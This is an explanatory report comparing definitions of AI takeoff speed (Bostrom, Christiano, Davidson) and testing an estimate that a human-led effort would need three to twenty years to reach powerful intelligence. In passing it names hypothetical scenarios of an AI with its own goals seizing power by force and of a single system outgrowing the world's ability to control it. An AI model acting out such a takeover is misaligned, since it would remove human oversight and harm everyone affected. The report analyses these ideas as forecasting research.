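# How long a human-led effort to build powerful intelligence would take, and what makes takeoff slow or fast

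## What takeoff means and how its speed is measured

Takeoff is the transition from AI that is merely useful, or about as capable as people, to AI far more capable than people. The idea rests on a feedback loop. AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, and as they improve they can do more of it. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an introduction for general readers, gives an example in which programming assistants do 1% of the work of making a new AI and better systems could do 2%, 5% or 50%. An AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do anything people do) could do all of it, faster than people and in millions of copies. If the loop is strong, progress speeds up. If past progress doesn't help future progress, the field moves at a constant pace and no takeoff happens.

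Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff in his *Takeoff speeds report*, points out that a faster takeoff leaves less time to act on warning signs and to do safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. It also makes it more likely that one actor gets far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

By one estimate, an organisation that works mainly by improving its research methods, with people doing the inventing, would take roughly three to twenty years to reach powerful intelligence. Powerful intelligence here means a system, whether software or people with tools, that far outperforms today's best research groups across many fields. Whether three to twenty years counts as a slow takeoff depends on the definition, and definitions differ on when to start measuring, when to stop and what to measure.

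### Takeoff and timelines

In the field's jargon, a timeline is the time from today until AI first reaches some level. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary of November 2026, uses the word this way and warns that people have different milestones in mind. A takeoff starts at a milestone, and a forecast of its length does not include when that milestone will be reached. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2050 has a short timeline but expects a slow takeoff. A forecast of human-level AI in January 2070 and superintelligence by that summer combines a long timeline with a fast takeoff.

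In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about extinction from AI now expect a short timeline and a slow takeoff, with AGI arriving very soon but transforming the physical world only very gradually. She cautions that people with the very shortest timelines often have a mild version of AGI in mind, which makes the takeoff that follows look longer than it would under a stricter definition.

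The wait for AGI and the speed of takeoff are distinct but probably not independent, and whether a faster takeoff goes with a longer or shorter wait depends on what one holds fixed. Davidson argues that if the computing power needed to train AGI is fixed, a faster takeoff goes with a longer wait, because the weaker systems along the way did less to speed things up. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* similarly claims that a slow and continuous takeoff is more likely if timelines are short. Cotra instead thinks that people who believe in a slower takeoff should probably also expect a longer wait for fully automated science. Presumably she lets the difficulty of the research vary, and hard research would delay both the start and the end of takeoff.

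### The clock, the economy and the task list

The oldest of the common measures is clock time. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from a roughly human-level system to strong superintelligence. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of competing usages, quotes his end point as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* lists Bostrom's intermediate stages in order. The first is the crossover, where most of the inputs to further improvement come from the AI itself. Later, a single system becomes as capable as the whole of human civilisation, and it reaches strong superintelligence only after that.

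The durations are clear enough, but the start and end points are less so. The research group AI Impacts notes that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous, and Cotra calls both AGI and superintelligence "very slippery" terms. Two people watching the same systems could date the start of Bostrom's takeoff years apart. Others use different start and end points. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, as thinking that a "takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening". His takeoff ends when AI research is fully automated, which may happen before Bostrom's begins.

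Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, measures takeoff by world output, the value of everything the world's economies produce, rather than by levels of intelligence. As he restates the test in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, takeoff is slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. On the natural reading, the four years must end before the single year begins. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year, against a recent rate of about 3%, so even a "slow" takeoff would mean an economy unlike any in living memory. Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* labels a third case "no takeoff", in which output never doubles within a year.

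Christiano chose this test because he thinks the real dispute is about what the world will look like before AGI. He expects weaker systems to have radically changed the world by the time AGI arrives, while believers in a fast takeoff expect it to look fairly normal until somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage.

Davidson generalises the test by dividing each doubling time by the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. In the historical series he uses, each doubling between 1100 and 1913 took between a third and a half as long as the one before. Every ratio since 1913 has been below 2, and the doubling that ended in 2019 took about 19 years.

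His own main measure concerns tasks. The clock starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and stops when it could do the same for all of them, and each of these terms has a fixed meaning:

- A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts and the turning of the wrench does not.
- The percentage weights tasks by money. The weight of a task is the total that people earned while doing it in 2020, divided by everything people earned that year.
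- "Readily" means that adapting the work to the AI would be profitable, and that organisations could finish adapting it within a year if they made it a priority.
- "Automate" adds a condition on quantity. If people write a billion emails a day, there must be enough computing power for AI to write more than a billion as good.

Davidson roughly estimates that AI doing 20% of this work would add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, though the measure only requires that AI could do the work. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he expects a longer takeoff when he counts tasks in AI research instead of tasks in the whole economy. AI could probably do 20% of AI research tasks before it could do 20% of tasks in the whole economy, so the measured takeoff would start sooner.

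### Duration, smoothness and locality

"Slow" can refer to at least three properties of a takeoff: its duration from start to end, its smoothness (the absence of jumps), and its locality (whether one project gets far ahead of the rest of the world or many advance together). The abstract of Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* mixes these properties when it contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread more widely.

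*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* measures smoothness using an approach from the researcher Katja Grace, who sizes a jump by the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. A takeoff is continuous if it roughly follows the course that past progress suggests. But the measure depends on which past period one extrapolates from. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, so a forecaster extrapolating only from the earlier century would have been badly wrong, even if no single invention counted as a jump.

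A smooth takeoff can be short because its length is a distance divided by a speed, and neither has to involve a jump. Davidson gives a worked case. Suppose that training AGI takes a million times as much effective computation as training some weaker system, where "effective" means that better algorithms count as extra computation. Let spending on training grow at 30% a year, the computation each dollar buys at 40%, and the efficiency of algorithms at 40%. These are continuous rates and so add up to 110%, and the time to cross the gap is

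ln(1,000,000) / 1.1 ≈ 12.6 years.

If growth were four times as fast, the curve would be just as smooth, but the crossing would take only a little over three years. Narrowing the gap also shortens the crossing. A commenter on *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* imagines that the first transformative AI needs 3 × 10^33 arithmetic operations of training and that superintelligence needs 10^34. Both might be far in the future, but superintelligence needs only about three times as much computation, and the commenter supposes that the two arrive a year apart. In that case, a long timeline would be followed by a smooth, short takeoff.

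The post objects that people have for years called a smooth takeoff "slow", which newcomers and policymakers will take to mean more time, although a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, AI helps with AI development throughout, whereas in a sharp one most of that help comes near the end. The post recommends the terms "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". Several commenters disliked those too, and one pointed out that "slow" means more than ten years to some people and more than six months to others. He suggested naming a start and an end and giving a number for the time between them.

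Christiano had written that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of fast takeoff, called this phrasing disingenuous because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to come later, counting from the present. Both statements can be true, because Christiano counted back from superintelligence and Yudkowsky counted forward from 2021. Part of their disagreement was therefore about timelines.

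The complaint seems right, and most readers will take "slow" and "fast" to describe duration anyway. In this report, unless the term is attributed to an author, "slow takeoff" means a takeoff that lasts years or longer, and "fast takeoff" means one that lasts less than about a year.

Whether a takeoff is local is also a separate question from how long it takes. Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff" is local, with a single system quickly outgrowing the rest of the world's ability to control it. The economist Robin Hanson rejected that picture and expected many projects to advance more or less together. As *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* observes, he also argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in a matter of months, even though people often call his view "slow".

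### Capability and economic effect

Bostrom and Davidson measure takeoff speed by what AI can do, while Christiano measures it by the effect on the economy. Davidson calls these capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff, and shows that either can be faster than the other. Regulation and safety concerns might keep advanced AI out of most businesses for decades, so that its capabilities grow quickly but its impact grows slowly. They might also prevent almost all economic impact until an AI with its own goals seizes power by force, in which case the impact would be more abrupt than the growth in capabilities.

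Even without regulation, physical limits keep economic output from growing as fast as AI capability. In Davidson's growth model, an unlimited supply of thinking multiplies world output only about fourfold if machinery and technology stay at their present level, because production still needs physical inputs, such as bricks for houses.

The lag between AI being able to do work and actually doing it could be long. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116. The framing of questions strongly affects answers in such surveys, and the 69-year gap is hard to take literally, but respondents clearly treated the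 two as separate events. *My AI Opinions* (June 2026) calls the lag a "diffusion gap", which it defines as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. It gives even odds that this gap will be less than ten years.

All this bears on Christiano's test, because a gradual rise in capability can still fail it. In the scenario of *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, AI improves steadily but makes up so little of the economy that output hardly notices until AI is close to transformative. A reply under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives the condition for this. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is simply human output plus AI output. Set human output at 1 and hold it there, and let AI output *a* multiply by *g* each year. The first one-year doubling begins when

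1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2).

If AI output triples each year, the one-year doubling begins when *a* = 1 and total output is 2. Four years earlier AI output was 1/81, so the economy has nearly doubled over those four years, and any ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. The takeoff is therefore slow. If AI output grows tenfold each year, the one-year doubling begins when *a* is 1/8. The economy has grown by only about an eighth by then, so the takeoff is fast. AI output grows smoothly in both cases, and whether the takeoff is slow or fast depends on whether that growth is less or more than about threefold a year.

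In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky objects that economic statistics would not register takeoff in time to be useful, because he expects world output to stay near its trend until the world ends abruptly. One can accept the point about measurement without sharing his forecast, since output is a lagging indicator, as Davidson also says. Davidson's capability measures avoid the lag, but they depend on the share of tasks that AI could readily automate, which nobody can currently observe.

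Christiano's recent forecasts show how far the measures can diverge. In his November 2026 lectures, he expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes him as seeing a reasonable chance of AI much better than people at almost everything within a year. The world economy has not been on course to double in four years, so if such systems arrived in 2027 and output soon doubled within a single year, the takeoff would be fast by his 2018 test.

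Cotra proposes a measure between the two kinds. It is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI automated all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the fast view, these fields would make centuries of progress within months of an explosion in software. On the slow view, AI must first automate the physical production of its own hardware, and the change takes a few years. Many sceptics expect a modest gain or none. Her measure captures effects on the world before they show up in national accounts.

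### One history, several verdicts

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2030 and all of them in January 2036, when it also counts as human-level, and that it becomes strongly superintelligent in October 2036. Its capability rises smoothly, at a dozen companies in several countries. The table shows two paths for world output, which differ in how willing firms are to adopt AI.

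| Start of year | Output, late adoption | Output, early adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 100 | 100 |
| 2031 | 103 | 104 |
| 2032 | 106 | 110 |
| 2033 | 109 | 126 |
| 2034 | 113 | 148 |
| 2035 | 117 | 180 |
| 2036 | 122 | 220 |
| 2037 | 131 | 310 |
| 2038 | 300 | 680 |

The takeoff lasts nine months on Bostrom's scale, from January to October 2036, and is moderate whichever path output follows. It lasts six years on Davidson's measure, on both paths. Davidson sets no cut-off for his measure, but six years is slow in the ordinary sense.

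By Christiano's test, the takeoff is fast with late adoption and slow with early adoption. With late adoption, output more than doubles during 2037, after growing only from 109 to 131 over the previous four years. With early adoption, output doubles from 110 to 220 between the start of 2032 and the start of 2036, and the yearly figures show no one-year doubling until 2037.

Davidson also reports how long annual economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. This takes about one year with late adoption (2036 to 2037) and about three with early adoption (2031 to 2034). None of the definitions depends on whether progress is concentrated in one place, so these verdicts would be the same if a single company had done all the work.

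### Where three to twenty years falls

In the ordinary sense the whole range is slow, since even its low end lasts years. On Bostrom's scale, three years is moderate and twenty years is slow, though he draws no exact line between "years" and "decades". This comparison uses his durations but not his end points. He measures takeoff from the arrival of a human-level machine, whereas an effort in which people still supply the ideas starts with people and their tools, and it takes place before his crossover, however good the tools are.

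Under Christiano's test, whether a takeoff is fast or slow depends on the path of output as well as the dates. The six-year transition in the invented case came out fast or slow according to how soon firms adopted AI. A twenty-year transition could be fast if output stayed near its trend for the first nineteen years, and a three-year transition could be slow if the economy was already growing quickly before it began.

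Davidson's measure is the hardest to match to an estimate of three to twenty years of human-led work. It ends when AI could do every cognitive task, including having the ideas and judging the results. An effort that depends on people for those things has not reached that point. The human-led work could therefore cover part of his interval or come before it, but it could not last until the end unless people chose to keep doing the inventing. The low end of the range coincides with his median of about three years in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, but this is weak agreement because his three years include the period in which machines take over the inventing.

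## The estimate of three to twenty years, premise by premise

The estimate of three to twenty years is a judgement, with no published derivation, model or data set to check. The argument for it would make the figure reasonable if its premises held. The estimate applies to a method-focused organisation, meaning one that relies on better research methods rather than on one finished system or the largest stock of hardware. Machines may still do much of the work.

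The three to twenty years could be counted from when the organisation begins work, or from when it first has a marked advantage over its rivals, such as solving in a month problems that take them a year. Suppose a group works for eight years before it gains a marked advantage, then spends four more turning that advantage into powerful intelligence. The effort takes twelve years by the first count and four by the second, and both figures fall within the range.

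If the estimate is counted from a project's first advantage, rivals may copy its methods before it finishes. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* is an essay on whether a gradual takeoff could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a lead large enough to dominate the world. It treats technological leads of 0.3 to 3 years as reasonably common today. With a lead of that size, rivals reach the leader's present level within three years, so an organisation that needed ten more years would have to keep inventing long after its original methods had become common knowledge. The essay gives a front-runner in AI a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for a few years. It argues that nobody achieved world domination in the Industrial Revolution because imitators had decades, and an entire economy to steal from. By that reasoning, a twenty-year effort is much more exposed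 to copying than a three-year one.

### The argument and its arithmetic

The case for the estimate has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The organisation advances by inventing better methods.
2. People do the inventing.
3. Each round of inventing, testing and teaching a method takes people months or years.
4. Powerful intelligence requires several rounds.
5. So the whole effort takes years.

In a single round, a research group might notice that its members spend weeks on experiments that could never have settled their question. Someone would then devise a way to screen experiments in advance. The group would try it on a few projects, wait some months to see whether those projects do better, and then train everyone else. The search for the next method would benefit fully only after that training.

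Six rounds of six months take three years, and ten rounds of two years take twenty. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how many rounds such an effort would need or how long they would last. Other combinations are just as easy to defend, such as ten rounds of six months, which take five years, or six rounds of two years, which take twelve. The rounds may also change in length. If better methods speed up the search for further methods, so that each round takes 20% less time than the one before, ten rounds starting at two years take about nine years instead of twenty. If the easy improvements come first and each round takes 20% longer, six rounds starting at six months take about five years instead of three.

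The estimate also depends on an unstated assumption about how much each round raises capability. Suppose powerful intelligence means ten times the capability of today's best research groups. Six rounds are enough if each raises capability by about 47%, and ten are enough if each raises it by about 26%. If a typical new method adds only 10%, the organisation needs 25 rounds, which take twelve and a half years at six months each and fifty years at two years each. The estimate therefore requires that one good method make an entire research organisation a quarter to a half more capable, and that the organisation find such methods many times. That is a large effect for a single method, and there is little historical evidence on whether methods achieve it.

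### Engelbart's group

Better ways of working together have raised human capability in the past. In *The Intelligence Explosion*, Meyer reports an argument by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas that every earlier intelligence explosion was social. In their account, language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. If that is right, better methods can raise capability a great deal. But these changes took whole societies very long periods, and the estimate concerns a single organisation over at most two decades.

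Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) discuss a case much closer to the estimate in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a collection of blog posts from late 2008 in which they argued about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which would develop a set of tools that could each be used to improve others in the set. It would improve them round after round and keep the results to itself, until its costs were so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement among tools have ever substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

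Of anyone Hanson knew, Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart published a plan for using computers to augment human intellect, in which a team would build tools to help it build better tools. His team developed the mouse, a working hypertext publishing system and forerunners of the graphical interface. In 1968 it demonstrated these, along with video conferencing and email, to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but he did expect the approach to go far. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving its tools.

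Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed a key insight, and doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped him much. Effective tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. On this reading, a small closed group has too few people to supply them, however good its central idea.

Yudkowsky thought the tools helped with the wrong part of the work. Cutting and pasting text is much easier on a computer than on a typewriter, but the writer still has to come up with good sentences and arguments, which is the hard part. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's intellectual labour goes into struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% shrinks to 2%. Yudkowsky wrote that things might have gone differently if each click of the mouse had raised the user's IQ by one point.

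He also pointed to the engineers outside the group. An organisation that creates only 1% of the progress it uses, and gets the rest from outside, gains only 0.5% overall from a 50% improvement in its own methods. He and Hanson largely agree on this, but their remaining disagreement affects the estimate. If progress is limited by the lack of a large community, a method-focused organisation can get one by opening its tools to outsiders, though it would give up its secrecy. If creative thought is scarce instead, openness will not help much, and the organisation needs methods that improve the thinking itself.

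One could also argue that Engelbart's programme succeeded, though Engelbart was not the one who benefited. Personal computers, the web and search engines augment the intellect of billions of people, and engineers use them to build the next generation of these tools. Yudkowsky replied that "foom" should apply only to things that grow very fast relative to the observer. Computing spread through the whole economy over decades, and no small group got far ahead of everyone else.

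Engelbart's case is a weaker test of the estimate than either reading suggests. He lost his funding roughly ten years after his plan, in the middle of the three-to-twenty-year range. His group had not built powerful intelligence by then, but it had no chance to show what another ten years would have brought. Money is also a limit in its own right. Tim Tyler discusses J Storrs Hall's argument that a machine intelligence would have to spend most of its resources on earning a living and would have little left for improving itself. Tyler replies that a small fraction of a very large revenue would still be an enormous research budget. That may be true of a machine that already earns a great deal, but a young organisation with no product to sell depends on outside funding, as Engelbart did.

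The premise that the organisation advances by its own methods is false if most of its progress comes from faster hardware, larger budgets or discoveries by others. It would then advance at roughly the pace of the outside world, and the quality of its methods would be little help in predicting when it built powerful intelligence.

### Feedback gain

Yudkowsky's diagnosis of Engelbart has a simple mathematical form, which he borrowed from nuclear chain reactions. In a pile of uranium, each atom that splits releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The reaction grows if each fission causes more than one further fission on average, and dies out if it causes fewer. For a self-improving system, the corresponding quantity is feedback gain, written *k*, which is the further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible.

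His example in the debate is an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they do the same thing faster. If someone runs the compiler on its own code, it might become 20% faster. In most cases the gains stop there, because the faster compiler finds the same improvements as before. But if the compiler had always run out of time before it finished searching, the faster version searches 20% further and finds 20% more, which brings the total speedup to 24%. The next pass brings it to 24.8%, and the series levels off at 25%. Here *k* is 0.2, because each gain is a fifth of the one before.

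In general, if the first step counts as 1, the total improvement is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*), provided that *k* is below 1.

The total is twice the first step when *k* = 0.5 and ten times when *k* = 0.9. When *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. The table gives the totals as multiples of the first step, which counts as a round.

| *k* | After six rounds | After ten rounds | Eventually |
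|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.69 | 6.51 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 9.93 | 25.96 | no limit |

The formula describes how much each round of improvement yields, not how long the round takes. A system with *k* = 1.2 and two-year rounds improves without limit, at least until physical limits bring *k* down, but ten rounds still take twenty years.

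The formula also describes the effects of one initial improvement, whereas people in a research organisation keep having new ideas. Suppose they contribute one new unit of improvement every round, and *k* is 0.5. Each round then brings that unit plus half of the previous round's gain, so the gains run 1, 1.5, 1.75, and approach 2. The organisation settles at twice the pace it would have had without feedback. With *k* = 0.9, the pace rises towards ten times the original, although after ten rounds it has reached only about six and a half times. So a method-focused organisation can make steady progress with *k* well below 1, as long as people keep inventing, and the estimate does not depend on a runaway process.

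Nobody has measured *k* for a research organisation. Yudkowsky put it far below 1 for Engelbart's tools, and supposed in passing that a computer gives a 10% advantage in solving various problems. A commenter under the original post, *Recursion, Magic*, found it hard to believe that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one with the equipment of 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied in a later post that even a 50% gain in office productivity would prove little unless it led to tools that brought about further gains. He has a point, since *k* can be small even when the first gain is large. But the commenter's example of making better computer tools is harder to dismiss, because gains in toolmaking are the kind that feed back.

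A closed loop doesn't guarantee a high *k* either. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could revise them, including the ones it used for revising heuristics. It became champion of the war game *Traveller* without having played a human opponent before. Yudkowsky considered it more recursive than human beings, who cannot redesign their own brains. Yet its improvements led to too few further improvements, and its progress stalled even though Lenat helped by pruning its heuristics. Yudkowsky attributes this to a lack of insight, by which he means abstract knowledge that makes a wide range of problems easier to solve. If he is right, a human organisation has an advantage over Eurisko because its people have insight, but they are also the hardest part of the loop to speed up.

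### Whether Intel already improves itself

The usual argument for an intelligence explosion is that each improvement makes a system better at improving itself. That reasoning isn't specific to software. A company is also more capable than any individual in many respects and works on improving itself, so anyone who expects an intelligence explosion from machines but not from companies needs to explain the difference.

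Ramez Naam, a software engineer, used this to argue against an explosion. In a 2010 passage quoted in Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, he describes the chipmaker Intel as a superintelligence that already improves itself. Its large teams of people and computers design microprocessors, which make the design computers more powerful, so those computers can run better simulations and take over more of the design work. Yet Intel, like Google and most technology companies that reach a reasonable size, grew more slowly in percentage terms as it got larger. Naam concludes that self-improvement need not lead to runaway growth, because there is also negative feedback.

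Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* proposes testing the strength of such a loop by asking how much the pace of chip improvement would change if Intel's engineers of 2008 had computers from 1998, or sealed computers from 2018 that revealed nothing about how they work. Computing power was doubling about every 18 months, and he guessed that the doubling time would become something like 19 months with the old machines and 17 with the new. If he was right, the feedback is very weak, because ten years of progress, which is about a hundredfold gain in computing power, would make the engineers only about 6% faster.

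Yudkowsky admitted he did not work at Intel. A commenter objected that the newest chips were too complex to design without simulation, which 1998 hardware could not have handled. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines and pay more for computing, but conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real difficulty. Another commenter thought the bottleneck was making ever smaller circuits work reliably.

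Both sides could be right, because a tool can be indispensable even if better versions of it would help little. Chip designers may need the current generation of chips to produce the next, but gain little from computers ten years more advanced. In that case, the loop sustains the usual rate of progress without accelerating it, which is consistent with the steady doubling that the industry long achieved.

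Some of the disagreement is also about what "recursive self-improvement" means. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the term for everything from cases where people still do almost all of the work to cases where AI does most of it. Intel's loop would surely count by that definition. But Naam's observation about slowing growth concerns speed, which the definition does not determine.

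Data on companies in general give him some support. Luís Bettencourt and Geoffrey West studied more than 23,000 publicly traded companies and found that profit per employee falls as companies add employees. West blames bureaucracy. Profit per employee is a poor measure of inventiveness, and an ordinary company has little reason to redesign how it thinks. Still, the result counts against any version of the estimate in which the organisation speeds up mainly by hiring.

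### If people stop doing the inventing

*Sustained Strong Recursion* also describes a version of Intel in which people are no longer the fixed point of the loop. Suppose that the engineers, and everyone else in the economy, are uploads: human minds running as software on the chips that the company makes. Computing speed doubles in the first 18 months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling, which also takes 18 months of their time, takes nine months by the calendar. The one after takes four and a half. The doublings would all be over within

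18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months.

Let *y* be the time the engineers have experienced and *t* the calendar time. If chip speed grows as *e*^*y* and also sets the speed of thought, then d*y*/d*t* = *e*^*y*. The solution is *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), which becomes infinite at the finite date *C*. Yudkowsky notes that physical limits rule this out. He uses the scenario to show how much depends on whether engineers use computers or run on them, and doesn't present it as realistic. Chips six doublings ahead would make the uploaded civilisation 64 times as fast, but he guesses they would hardly help Intel's human engineers. At 64 times human speed, a halt in chip progress that lasted ten years for the uploaded engineers would take about eight weeks of calendar time.

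Hanson objected that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without making growth accelerate, and that the model leaves out parts of the simplest standard growth models. These are fair criticisms of the numbers, but the model still shows why the estimate depends so much on the premise that people do the inventing. Under that premise, the slowest part of the loop stays at a constant speed.

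The premise fails if AI takes over the inventing. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines the hypothesis that AI able to automate AI research would set off a runaway feedback loop. The paper argues that improvements in software alone, such as better training methods, could raise performance on existing hardware, whereas sceptics often say the loop would have to wait for better chips.

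Vinding doubts that human engineers are the main bottleneck. He argues that even a million times as many agents writing better software would soon run into other limits, such as hardware production and energy, and that the task would again be to advance the entire economy. If he is right, the premise could fail and the effort could still take years.

Automation would make the estimate irrelevant to any organisation that had handed the inventing to machines, but it would not exactly refute the estimate, which is about efforts that people lead. How far AI laboratories have handed over the inventing is an empirical question. In an intermediate case, machines might propose a thousand methods a day while people judge which of them work. Judging would then be the slow step, and the length of a round would depend on how quickly people could do it.

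### What human timescales are

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom finds it hard to see how even the most radical improvements in organisations could produce anything faster than a slow takeoff, because "organizations operated by humans are confined to work on human timescales". He defines a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or longer, so his claim implies a longer time than the estimate of three to twenty years.

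He is writing about the average efficiency of organisations, and one exceptional group might move faster. Also, the fact that people work on human timescales does not by itself imply that the effort would take decades. Six rounds of six months each are at a human pace and add up to three years. To get decades, one also has to assume that the rounds are long or that there are many of them, and the quoted reason supports neither assumption.

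Katja Grace, commenting on the passage, asked how fast human timescales are. Organisations usually consist of people and equipment, and she gave securities trading as an example that hardly seems to happen at human speed. This raises the question of how fast an organisation of people can operate.

Part of the answer is that the estimate concerns the time it takes to work out how to act, rather than the time it takes to act. *Superintelligence 5*, another guide to Bostrom's book, uses the retailer Target as an example. A shop can stop a thief as quickly as a person can stop someone from taking their chewing gum, because an employee is standing there ready to respond. The organisation did its thinking earlier, when it designed the procedures and incentives that put the employee there, which may have taken months or years. Similarly, trading programs act in a fraction of a second on strategies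 that people took much longer to devise.

Testing takes time however fast anyone thinks. If a method is supposed to improve year-long projects, its inventors have to wait about a year for the first full results. Running many trials at once does not shorten any of them. Some physical experiments are slow by nature, and others require apparatus that takes time to build.

Teaching can take even longer. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* estimates that people need 16 years to develop their full fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems, and 20 more to become a head hardware architect, because people learn through practice and setbacks. If these rough figures are close to right, no organisation can train its own experts from scratch within three to twenty years. It has to recruit people who already have the expertise and teach them new methods in months.

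The premise that a round takes months or years would fail if testing and teaching became nearly instantaneous. If a round consists of two months of inventing, three of testing and one of teaching, six rounds take three years. If the group could test the method overnight on stored data and distribute it as an update to software that everyone already uses, each round would take about two months and six rounds would take one year. That is below the bottom of the range, even though people still come up with every idea. The speedup would be greatest for methods implemented in software, and smallest for those that depend on slow experiments or on changing how people think.

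### How many rounds

The number of rounds is the least certain part of the argument. Yudkowsky observes that major insights often lead to others but cannot be repeated for the same gain. Nobody could repeat the thinking that led Newton to calculus and get a calculus twice as powerful. Each round therefore needs a new idea, and ideas vary greatly in scope. Hanson suggests that their scope follows something like a power law, with many insights that help on a narrow range of problems and a few that help on a very wide range. An organisation that found two or three of the rare ones early would need far fewer rounds than one that relied on small improvements. This difference alone could account for much of the gap between three and twenty years.

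One idea might even be enough. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that intelligence has a simple core, not yet discovered, that is far more powerful than today's language models. Once researchers had it, they would need very little further research to get from a system that seems unimpressive to superintelligence, whereas the scenario *AI 2027* assumes that the same step takes millions of person-years of work. Byrnes acknowledges that his view is unusual. If he is right, takeoff would be extremely sharp even without recursive self-improvement, and the premise of several rounds would be false. The organisation might still spend years looking for the idea, so the total time from its founding could fall within the estimate, but the time from its first marked advantage would be much shorter than three years.

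Rounds can also overlap. If a better way of choosing experiments and a better way of writing software don't depend on each other, two teams can develop them at the same time, so ten methods need not take as long as ten rounds. Multiplying the number of rounds by their length gives the total time only if each method builds on the one before.

There are also reasons to expect more than ten rounds. *Why AI may not foom* argues that if machine intelligence grows smoothly, a system as capable as all the world's AI researchers together would progress at the rate they do, and would take decades to double its intelligence. A human organisation matches only part of that community. If it progressed equally slowly and needed several doublings, it would take much longer than twenty years.

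No number of rounds would be enough if better methods cannot lift a group beyond what its members' brains allow. Yudkowsky remarked in 2008 that no software yet developed could turn an average user into Engelbart. The estimate does not require such software, because an organisation can recruit exceptional people and divide problems among them. But today's best research groups already do both, and the estimate assumes that such people, working together with better and better methods, can far outperform those groups.

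## How research effort and difficulty set the pace

Multiplying the number of rounds by their length treats every round as a step of fixed size. A more general approach asks how fast capability is improving at a given moment and what that speed depends on. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom starts from a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = research effort / recalcitrance.

Research effort, which Bostrom calls optimisation power, is the quality-adjusted work that goes into making the system more capable. Recalcitrance is the amount of this work each further gain requires. Doubling the effort or halving the recalcitrance doubles the rate of improvement.

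Research effort and recalcitrance can both change during a takeoff. Effort rises when a project hires more people, raises more money or draws on a growing outside field. Recalcitrance usually rises as researchers use up the easy improvements, but it can also fall. If a single missing idea is holding AI back, as Byrnes believes, recalcitrance is very high until somebody finds it and very low just afterwards.

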